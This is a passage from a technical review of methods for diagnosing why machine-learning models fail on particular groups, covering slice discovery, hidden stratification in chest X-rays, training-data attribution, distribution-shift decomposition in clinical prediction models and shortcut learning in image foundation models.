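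Of those 136, 70 (51%) were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct hypotheses for each source and the results of two alternative checks. The first compares accuracy on the matching pictures with accuracy on all test pictures of the object. The second does the same but searches for pictures that match the description better than they match the object's name.

| Source of the slices | Main check | Compared with all pictures | Different search |
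|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73 | 53 | 89 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 41 | 67 |
| Random errors | 35 | 20 | 48 |
| All | 51 | 37 | 68 |

Domino did significantly better than random errors in every check. PlaneSpot always scored between the two, but its lead over random errors was never significant in these three comparisons. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on the method used to find matching pictures. CLIP seems to favour clear, unobstructed views. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures most similar to the prompt but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures.

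Domino's lead may be partly due to the check, because Domino forms its clusters with CLIP and the researchers also used CLIP to find the test pictures. The researchers left out hypotheses with few matching pictures, which probably removed many about rare groups, the ones most likely to be under-represented.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Earlier evaluations often treated a slice as useful if one description fitted most of its pictures. Domino and PlaneSpot both succeeded by this standard. The participants' descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 pictures in a slice from either method, compared with 9 for random errors. But for these slices, the number of matching pictures had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 pictures matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods.

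Plumb and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose a network recognises 90 out of 100 pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the ten it got wrong. "Zebras with people" describes all ten, and the network's accuracy on them is 0%, but its accuracy on the whole group is 90%, which may be no worse than on other pictures of zebras. This slice of ten is a biased sample of the group, so a developer has to test the description on pictures outside the slice.

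People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed from one another for 30%. Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and Johnson and colleagues counted descriptions as equivalent if either annotator did, so a stricter rule would have shown more disagreement. Several participants wanted to see more pictures while writing, which would have let them test a description before committing to it.

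Even a correct hypothesis about where the network fails doesn't explain why it fails there. All three participants gave the same description of one slice of the data, which showed broccoli on pizza. If the network does badly on such pictures, the training data may contain too few of them, the network may rely on surroundings that a pizza lacks, or the pieces of broccoli may be small and partly hidden.

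### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

An expert in the field may be able to suggest why a model fails as well as which group it fails on. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on NIH chest X-rays. In the paper, *hidden stratification* means that a single label covers unrecorded subgroups on which a model may perform very differently.

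A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a pneumothorax. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the cases had a drain. The network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because those with a drain were already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

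Simple clustering of the network's activations partly recovered the same division. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of cases had a drain, and in the cluster with few errors, 84% did. It failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%), even though the radiologist's labels had shown a clear difference in performance on implants. Failing to find a weak group by clustering is therefore little evidence that none exists.

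*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used slice discovery to explain a performance gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. Earlier studies had found that the gap remained when the training data contained equal numbers of both sexes, so under-representation alone could not explain it. Clustering suggested that chest drains were a cause. The network gave higher scores to X-rays with a drain whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. In the CheXpert collection, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women, so a network that relied on drains would raise more false alarms for men.

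When the researchers made drains equally common among the men and women in the test set, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a shortcut caused much of the gap, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that no gap remains. The slices also differed in the patients' other diseases, but Olesen and colleagues did not examine this difference further. As with the skin-lesion classifiers, differences in disease could explain part of a gap between groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels.

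Olesen and colleagues also found an apparently new shortcut, for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). They labelled 100 X-rays from each of the best and worst slices. Among patients without the disease, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the worst slice and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst slice and 99% of the best. A network that treated the cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern, but nobody edited the cables out to test this explanation.

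### Naming attributes before grouping pictures

People find it hard to describe a cluster after it has been formed, so some newer tools label the pictures first. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had a GPT model list attributes that might affect a task, such as object colour, background clutter or image sharpness, and then tag every picture. HiBug2 searches combinations of these tags and reports those on which the tested network does badly. Each slice therefore comes with a description, such as "white teddy bear, not holding anything", which a ResNet18 classifier tended to confuse with a polar bear.

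Adding a tag to a combination can never increase the number of matching pictures, so once a combination matches fewer than ten, HiBug2 skips every longer combination that contains it. For combinations of four attributes, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking them all.

HiBug2 found 1,086 weak slices for the ResNet18 bear classifier, using three tags per slice and a cut-off of 20 percentage points below the overall accuracy. Some of these may be chance results. If a network is right 80% of the time, a random set of ten pictures has about a 3% chance of scoring below 60%, and a search through thousands of tag combinations will produce many such sets. As with the zebras, the hypothesis comes from the same pictures that seem to confirm it.

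Chen and colleagues also tried to separate errors caused by training data from errors caused by the difficulty of the task, by comparing the worst slices of different models. On average, four object detectors shared 86% of their worst slices, while three classifiers shared only 31%. The researchers concluded that the detectors' errors probably came from hard pictures and the classifiers' errors more from their training data. This is a useful clue, but three of the four detectors had been pretrained on COCO, so a gap in COCO could also produce shared errors. A stricter comparison would train one model design on several unrelated datasets.

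The evidence that HiBug2 helps people is much weaker than the evidence for Domino. Four practitioners compared it with its predecessor, HiBug, and all four preferred it on coherence, coverage, insight and overall experience. The study did not measure whether their conclusions about the classifier were correct.

### Blurring the training pictures

A developer can also look for affected training examples without an explanation or a description of the group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures in which the land or water background usually matches the kind of bird. Kumar trained a network as usual, blurred every training picture and flagged those whose predicted class changed.

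| Group | Training pictures | Flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after rebalancing | Accuracy with true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

For the second round of training, Kumar divided each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and sampled all four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels replaced the flags. Only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures belonged to the two small groups, but giving extra weight to the other 293 did little harm.

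Kumar proposes that the network applies a general rule to most pictures and memorises the exceptions, and that memorised answers are more fragile. The result could also come from the choice of blur, which removes the fine details of a bird but keeps the broad colours of the background. A network that uses both would then switch to the answer the background favours. If the shortcut were a small copyright tag, a blur could erase the tag and change the network's answers on the tagged pictures instead. Kumar tested one dataset with one training run and did not vary the strength of the blur, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

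### Tracing a group's errors to training examples

Kumar's flags identify examples that a network classifies insecurely. Training data attribution instead looks for the training examples that cause the network's errors on other pictures. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) extended this method from single errors to the errors of a whole group.

D3M approximates the network's score for the correct answer on a test picture z as a sum over the training examples in a set D:

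f(z) ≈ Σᵢ∈D τ(z)ᵢ

Training example i helps on z if τ(z)ᵢ is positive and hurts if it is negative. A method called TRAK estimates these numbers much as an influence function does, but compresses the gradients with a random projection so that the matrix it inverts is small. The researchers averaged the estimates over 100 networks, each trained on half the data.

For each group g in a labelled validation set, D3M averages the scores of its members to get τ(g)ᵢ. It then combines the groups, giving more weight to those with a larger loss ℓ:

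Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

Suppose there are only two groups, old women with a loss of 1 and old men with a loss of 0. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A training picture with a score of −0.4 for old women and +0.6 for old men has A = 0.73 × (−0.4) + 0.27 × 0.6 = −0.13. D3M removes every example with a negative A and retrains the network on the rest.

One test used a network that classifies faces as young or old. Its training data had 40,000 pictures of young women and old men and only 10,000 of old women and young men, so the network could use sex as a shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on this and two other tasks. The task in MultiNLI is to identify how two sentences are related, and words such as "not" are a misleading cue for contradiction.

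| Method | Group labels used | Age from faces | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 56.7 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | none | 76.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | validation data | 75.6 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Random removal until groups are equal | all data | 68.5 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | all data | 74.8 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

AUTO-D3M replaces the validation labels with guesses. It compares which training examples each validation picture depends on, finds the direction in which the pictures differ most, and splits each class along that direction. In ImageNet, this separated pictures of tench (a fish) with people from those without, and raw cauliflower from cooked. On MultiNLI, a person had to choose the direction, so that result was not fully automatic.

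On the faces, D3M needed to remove only about 10,000 pictures, while making the groups equal meant removing 30,000. Jain and colleagues also looked at what the harmful examples had in common. The most harmful sets included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Many of these pictures were mislabelled, such as platinum blond hair labelled grey. Removing the five worst sets raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. This was a smaller gain than D3M achieved by selecting individual pictures, but a person can check the reason for removing each set.

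### What removing or adding examples proves

Retraining tests the attribution scores, which are only estimates. If only the training data change, any clear rise in the group's accuracy must come from that change. The comparison with randomly removed examples shows whether the chosen examples were especially harmful.

Removing training examples can also help show whether errors come from a spurious correlation or from a shortage of examples. Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 85.5%. The network had received no new pictures of the small group, so the main cause of the errors was the link between bird and background, not the small number of examples. On MultiNLI, balancing the groups in the same way raised worst-group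 accuracy by only 0.6 points, possibly because it discarded too much useful data.

Removing examples can improve a model even if their labels were correct. For example, a correctly labelled picture of an old man can strengthen the link the model learns between age and sex. D3M may remove such pictures along with mislabelled ones, so the gain does not show how much each kind contributed. Correcting the labels and retraining without removing anything would measure the effect of the label errors separately.

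Adding examples is the natural remedy for under-representation, but the results are harder to interpret. Adding pictures of old women enlarges a small group and also weakens the correlation between age and sex, so a gain could come from either change. Adding pictures of all groups in their existing proportions would enlarge the small group without changing the correlation.

Chen and colleagues made nearly this comparison by adding either pictures from HiBug2's weak slices or the same number of random pictures. The bear classifier's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% with the targeted pictures and to 81.7% with the random ones. The random pictures gave almost two-thirds as large a gain, perhaps partly because they came from the same web searches as the test pictures. An object detector's score rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with targeted pictures and to 0.655 with random ones. That larger difference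 is better evidence that the detector lacked particular kinds of example.

These are average scores, and improving accuracy on one group can reduce it on others. When the researchers fine-tuned the bear classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. On weak slices tagged neither white nor sitting, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, probably because the network had adapted too closely to the 20 pictures.

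## Clinical prediction models moved to other patients: separating data causes from model causes

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how a developer can estimate, before paying to collect more examples, whether they would help a group on which a model performs poorly. Its examples include clinical prediction models, which hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of an outcome such as death or readmission.

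The method splits each group's error into three parts. One could train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size, and average the predictions.

- *Noise* (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available variables.
- *Bias* (B) is the error of the average prediction compared with that best predictor. The word is a statistical term here and does not mean prejudice.
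- *Variance* (V) is the error that arises because each trained model strays from the average.

For group a, the expected error is Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ, so the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Suppose certain patients have a 30% risk of dying, and three trained models predict 10%, 20% and 30%. The average prediction is 20%. Under squared error, the bias is (0.30 − 0.20)² = 0.010, the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 = 0.007, and the noise is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.210. They add up to 0.227, which is the models' average squared error. (For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, because a model that strays from a wrong majority vote corrects an error.)

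More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new variables reduce noise. If the groups differ in noise, equalising their errors requires new variables or deliberately making the model less accurate for one group.

### Learning curves as a test for under-representation

Noise and bias are hard to measure directly, so Chen and colleagues look at how a group's error changes with n, the number of training examples. They fit the curve

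error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose two groups follow error(n) = 2/√n + 0.10. A group with 10,000 examples has an error of 12%, and a group with 100 has 30%. Raising the smaller group to 400 examples would cut its error to 20%, so under-representation explains the gap. If the smaller group's error stayed at 30% no matter how many examples were added, the developer should look for the cause in the model or in missing variables.

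A flat curve does not show whether the data or the model is the cause, because δ contains both bias and noise. Training a second, more flexible model on the same data helps separate the two, since the noise is the same for both models. The test also depends on the labels being correct, and δ is hard to estimate from small samples.

In the clinical study, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Their logistic regression on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.81. They also sorted the notes by topic and measured the error within each topic.

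| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 2,327 | 832 | 18,377 | 3,761 |
| Died in hospital | 14.2% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Error, cancer notes | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 18.5% | 30.2% |
| Error, cardiac notes | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 20.4% |

The size of a group did not predict the model's error on it. Across all patients, the model did best on Hispanic patients, one of the smallest groups, and worst on those recorded as "Other". The "Other" group's higher death rate may be part of the reason, but the model's error differed greatly between Black and Hispanic patients, who died at similar rates.

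With more training data, the error fell in every group and seemed to level off, and some of the gaps narrowed. For cancer patients, the researchers estimated that more data would not help and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories, but they did not test this. A logistic regression on word counts may be too inflexible for these notes, which would also flatten the error curve. Because the researchers enlarged all groups together, the training data never included more than about 470 Asian patients, so the curves are weak evidence of how the error would change with several thousand.

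A more direct test is to vary the amount of data from one group while holding the other group's fixed. Chen and colleagues did this with a model that predicts book ratings from reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. They kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men.

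It also fell far below the best result on the full dataset, which had about as many reviews of women's books but many more of men's. So the proportions seem to have mattered in addition to the shortage, as they did for the Waterbirds networks. However, the researchers had also switched from a random forest to linear regression.

### A changed patient mix and a changed relation

A learning curve applies to one population. When a model's accuracy drops at a new hospital, as it did for the X-ray networks, the patients there may differ from the original ones in two ways. The *patient mix* may have changed, so that more patients are of a kind the model always predicted poorly. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Or the *relation* between inputs and outcome may have changed, so that patients with the same records now fare differently. This is called concept shift or outcome shift, and it would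 affect the pneumonia model if a new hospital did not send its asthmatics to intensive care.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 86% at the old hospital to 74% at the new one.

| | Share of old patients | Share of new patients | Accuracy, old hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Older | 20% | 50% | 70% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 86% | 74% |

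To find the effect of the changed mix, an analyst reweights the original patients so that older patients make up half the total weight. Each younger patient counts 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 times and each older one 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 times. The reweighted accuracy is 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 70% = 80%. The changed mix therefore accounts for six points of the drop, from 86% to 80%, and the changed relation for the other six, from 80% to 74%.

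Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the same split in terms of the error ℓ:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

E₀ and E₁ are averages over patients at the old and new hospitals, and Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) are the model's average errors at those hospitals for patients with inputs x. With the invented numbers, the equation is 26% − 14% = (20% − 14%) + 6%. Real records have too many variables for a table, so analysts train a classifier to predict which hospital a patient came from and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

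The split holds the model fixed and divides the drop in performance among changes in the data. It does not explain why the model was already worse on older patients at the original hospital. The model may have been trained on too few of them, been too simple, or lacked a variable that matters in old age. A learning curve for older patients would help to distinguish these causes, so the two methods work best together.

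### Sharing the drop among several causes

The size of each share depends on the order of the changes. If the relation changes first, overall accuracy with the old mix and the new accuracies is 0.80 × 86% + 0.20 × 62% = 81.2%, so the relation accounts for 4.8 points and the mix for 7.2. Shapley values, which SHAP uses to score image patches, average the shares over all orders, giving 5.4 points to the relation and 6.6 to the mix.

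*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to more than two causes. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. The graph divides the data into mechanisms, such as the distribution of age, or the distribution of vital signs among patients of a given age. For every combination of mechanisms, the method reweights the old data as if only those mechanisms had changed, and measures the model's performance. It then calculates each mechanism's Shapley value from these results.

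They tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to four in the South, using only 250 Southern patients. To create a clear difference between the regions, they left many older patients out of the Midwestern data. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted risks, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

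Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining the model improved its performance in the South by 10.8% and shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the two regions' data together or on the few Southern patients alone.

The result confirms that the method can find a known case of under-representation, though the repair largely reversed what Zhang and colleagues had done to the data. The 29.5% is age's share of the drop for a fixed model, while the 36.6% comes from a new model, so an attribution cannot predict exactly how much a repair will help. The other 70% of the drop came from mechanisms they did not try to fix.

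### Comparing only the patients that both sites share

Reweighting fails for patients whom the old hospital never saw. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle them separately in a method called DISDE. It constructs a shared population, which gives most weight to the kinds of people common at both sites:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

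Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of inputs x at the old and new sites. DISDE measures the drop in three steps:

1. From the old population to the shared one, with the old relation. A large drop means that the new site has more of the familiar cases that the model finds hard.
2. From the old relation to the new one, within the shared population.
3. From the shared population to the new one, with the new relation. A large drop means that the model does badly on people who were rare or absent in training.

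In the invented example, the shared population is 68% younger patients and 32% older patients, and the three steps lower performance by 2.3, 5.3 and 4.4 points. Because the relation's share of the same 12-point drop is 6, 5.4 or 5.3 points depending on the method, small differences between causes mean little.

Cai and colleagues used US census records, not clinical data, to predict whether people were employed. They created three known faults and tried a repair for each. The table gives the accuracy lost at each step, in percentage points, and the accuracy on the new population before and after the repair.

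| Fault | Hard but familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases | Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight existing data | 69% → 80% |

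In the first two rows, the largest loss indicates the repair that worked. The third row is less clear because its largest loss was on unfamiliar cases. Under this method, that should require new data, but reweighting the existing data was enough. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third steps can be arbitrary.

The first row also shows that a changed relation can come from a missing variable, in this case education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so residents of the two states who looked alike in the records had different chances of having a job. Within one state, the effect of education would have looked like noise. Adding education to the data helped, even without new training examples from Maryland.

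### Finding the variables responsible

A hospital that knows its patient mix changed still has to find out which patients or records to examine. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) rank individual variables without a full causal graph. They only have to divide the variables into baseline ones, such as age and sex, and later ones, such as diagnoses. A variable ranks high if a change in it explains much of the variation in accuracy loss across different kinds of patients.

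When a readmission model trained on one hospital's general patients was applied to patients with heart failure, its accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the mix of patients was different. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did not help. The ranking singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission.

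The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. As with the doctors' account of the asthma rule, nobody tested this explanation by changing the data or the model. The confidence intervals were also too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

In a later case, Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance, and accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether either kind of change has caused a large loss of accuracy in any sizeable subgroup, then tests which variables could explain the loss. It found one subgroup, 41.8% of the new patients, in which accuracy had dropped by 15.4 points.

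The number of visits to the emergency department ranked first for both the patient mix and the relation. The researchers suspected that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and they checked and found that the hospitals' data had been extracted differently. After they corrected this, the changed mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. This is the strongest clinical evidence here for a data cause, because the researchers found the error independently of the model and then removed it. Retraining could have hidden the error without correcting it.

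The case also shows that a difference in recording can look like both a different mix of patients and a different relation between predictors and outcome, even if the patients are the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes the same effect when clinicians change what they record or how often. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore recommends separating changes in the population from changes in how the data are produced, and using the records that data-processing tools already keep of where each variable came from.

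SHIFT flags a variable if its test cannot reject the hypothesis that the variable explains the loss, so with a small dataset it may flag variables that don't explain the loss. The first stage can also miss real faults. In a simulation with 8,000 people from each site, it detected a changed relation in a subgroup in only 56% of runs.

The choice of method can affect which variables appear to explain a model's losses. Both teams studied models that predict public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found that annual income was most important for the changed relation between inputs and outcome, while Singh and colleagues found that demographic variables could explain the losses. The models and samples differed, but Feng and colleagues' method also didn't rank age, sex or race, because they had treated these as baseline variables.

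### Overlap, causal graphs and labels

All these methods need enough similar patients at both sites. If the old hospital in the invented example had treated only two older patients in a thousand, each would count 250 times in the reweighted accuracy, and half of the estimate would depend on two people. If it had treated none, there would be no older patients to reweight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is not well defined when the populations do not overlap.

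Some methods avoid reweighting by training a model at each site and exchanging the models between sites. According to *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), this can make a difference in patient mix look like a difference in how patient features relate to outcomes. Each model makes extra errors on patients unlike those it was trained on, even if that relation is the same at every site.

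The same data can support different diagnoses, depending on the causal graph the analyst assumes. Suppose a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms as before. More patients then have the symptoms, and a patient with a given symptom is more likely to have the disease. If the graph runs from disease to symptoms, the method can assign the whole drop in performance to the disease's frequency. If the arrow is reversed, the method splits the drop between the change in how common the symptoms are and the change in how likely the disease is given the symptoms. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar error in a simulation where only the relation between input and outcome had changed. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the loss to the input's distribution, but with the reversed graph it spread the loss over both of that graph's mechanisms.

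Without labels from the new site, an analyst can estimate the effect of a different patient mix, but not the effect of a different relation between patient features and outcomes. In the example, the hospital would expect 80% accuracy and would not know that it had fallen further, to 74%. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions, which an analyst can observe without labels, but predictions can stay the same while errors increase.

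Labels from the new site can also follow a different standard. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. When the model moved to another annotator's labels, differences in annotation contributed 7.4% to the change in overlap between predicted and labelled lesions, and differences in the images contributed 1.6%. When it moved to another centre, annotation contributed 2.6% and the images 6.5%. In the first case, a hospital might retrain a sound model to match another annotator's habits. The contributions varied widely, though, with a spread of ±8.9% around the 7.4% average and ±9.1% around the 6.5% average. They had not yet checked the method on scans where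 the cause of the change was known.

Small samples are a problem even if every assumption holds. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the changed relation's true contribution was 0.169. With 1,000 samples, the typical error of the estimate was about 0.18, larger than the contribution. The error fell to about 0.12 with 10,000 samples and 0.04 with 50,000. It is therefore doubtful that 250 Southern patients were enough to divide the drop in the intensive-care study precisely.

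The measured drop is uncertain because the new sample is finite and the model learned from limited data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty. For one model and one validation sample, uncertainty about the model accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score but 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate. A hospital could therefore get a more precise Brier score by testing the model on more patients, but a more precise calibration slope would depend more on developing the model with more data.

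## Image foundation models: shortcuts that come from the learning method

Most of the faulty models described so far learned a shortcut because it helped them predict a label. An image foundation model learns from a large collection of pictures without task-specific labels, but its training can still make it respond strongly to text, faces or scanner noise. Any system built on it can inherit this weakness.

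The model converts each picture x into a representation Φ(x), a list of numbers. To build a COVID-19 detector, a developer can pass some labelled X-rays through the model and fit a small classifier to the results, often a linear one:

f(x) = w · Φ(x) + θ

The classifier tends to use whatever features the representation expresses strongly. Suppose printed text and diseased lungs predict the diagnosis equally well in the developer's X-rays, but the text has a value of 10 in the representation and the disease a value of 1. Training commonly penalises the sum of the squared weights. The weights that give an output of 1 with the smallest penalty are 10/101 for the text and 1/101 for the disease, so the text supplies 99% of the output.

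### Text that makes two X-rays similar

A foundation model has no class score for a heat map to explain. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead explained why a model represents two pictures as similar. They measured similarity as Φ(x) · Φ(x′) and divided it among pairs of image parts with a method called BiLRP:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

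For each number Φₖ in the representation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives one map per picture. The symbol ⊗ means that every part of the first map is multiplied by every part of the second. Suppose the text contributes 3 and the lungs 1 to Φₖ in one X-ray, and the text contributes 2 and the lungs 1 in another. The similarity is then (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 12. Text paired with text accounts for 6 of this, lungs paired with lungs for 1, and text paired with lungs for 5.

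The researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the NIH with 535 from the online COVID-19 collection, the same two sources DeGrave and colleagues used for their first dataset. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP linked the text on one image to the text on the other.

A linear classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified all the NIH test images correctly but wrongly labelled 40% of the negative images from the online collection as positive. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, traces the reliance on text to CLIP and calls such models "a single point of failure".

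The X-ray result is weak evidence that the learning method caused the fault. All the positive images came from the online collection, while about 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH. A classifier that recognised an image's source would raise the same false alarms with any representation that encoded the source. The researchers did not erase the text or train a supervised network on these X-rays for comparison.

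### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

They made that comparison with ordinary photographs. Besides CLIP, they tested SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which crop and recolour each picture in different ways and learn to give the altered copies similar representations. They trained linear classifiers on all three to recognise 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with a supervised network of the same ResNet-50 design for comparison.

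| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner of both photographs. When the researchers added a similar logo to every test picture, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and 55.1% of its errors were other kinds of truck labelled "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other networks. Only the logo had changed, so the test confirms that the classifier relied on it.

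The fish results are harder to interpret. The BiLRP maps for all three unsupervised models covered the people holding the fish, and CLIP's covered their faces. The researchers then selected pictures with people and reweighted the species so that a person was less useful as a clue. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points. But even the supervised network did worse on both subsets than on the full test set, so the subsets were probably harder for other reasons too. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on pictures with people than on pictures without them.

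The types of error are better evidence for the shortcut explanation. In more than 70% of their errors, SimCLR and Barlow Twins assigned the picture to one of the six species most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

### Factory defects and fine image noise

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of sound products and flag anything unusual. A simple one, D2Neighbors, scores a picture x by its distance to the most similar training pictures uⱼ:

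score(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

The soft minimum gives most weight to the nearest pictures. The researchers used the MVTec-AD collection and kept the five kinds of product on which the detector did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

A pixel map can show where a score comes from but not whether coarse shapes or fine noise produced it. The researchers therefore added a "virtual layer" that converts the picture into frequencies, from coarse to fine patterns, and back again. The two conversions cancel out, so the score stays the same, but LRP can divide it among the frequencies. Suppose a picture has two pixels, which differ from those of the nearest training picture by 3 and 1. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. Split by frequency, the same 10 consists of 8 from the average of the two differences (the coarse pattern) and 2 from the contrast between them (the fine pattern).

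For real products, part of the score came from fine detail unrelated to defects, such as wood grain. The researchers tested whether this mattered by switching to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths such detail away. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed defects and false alarms (1 is perfect). For the last two columns, they blurred all pictures before training and testing.

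| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, blurred | New resizing, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
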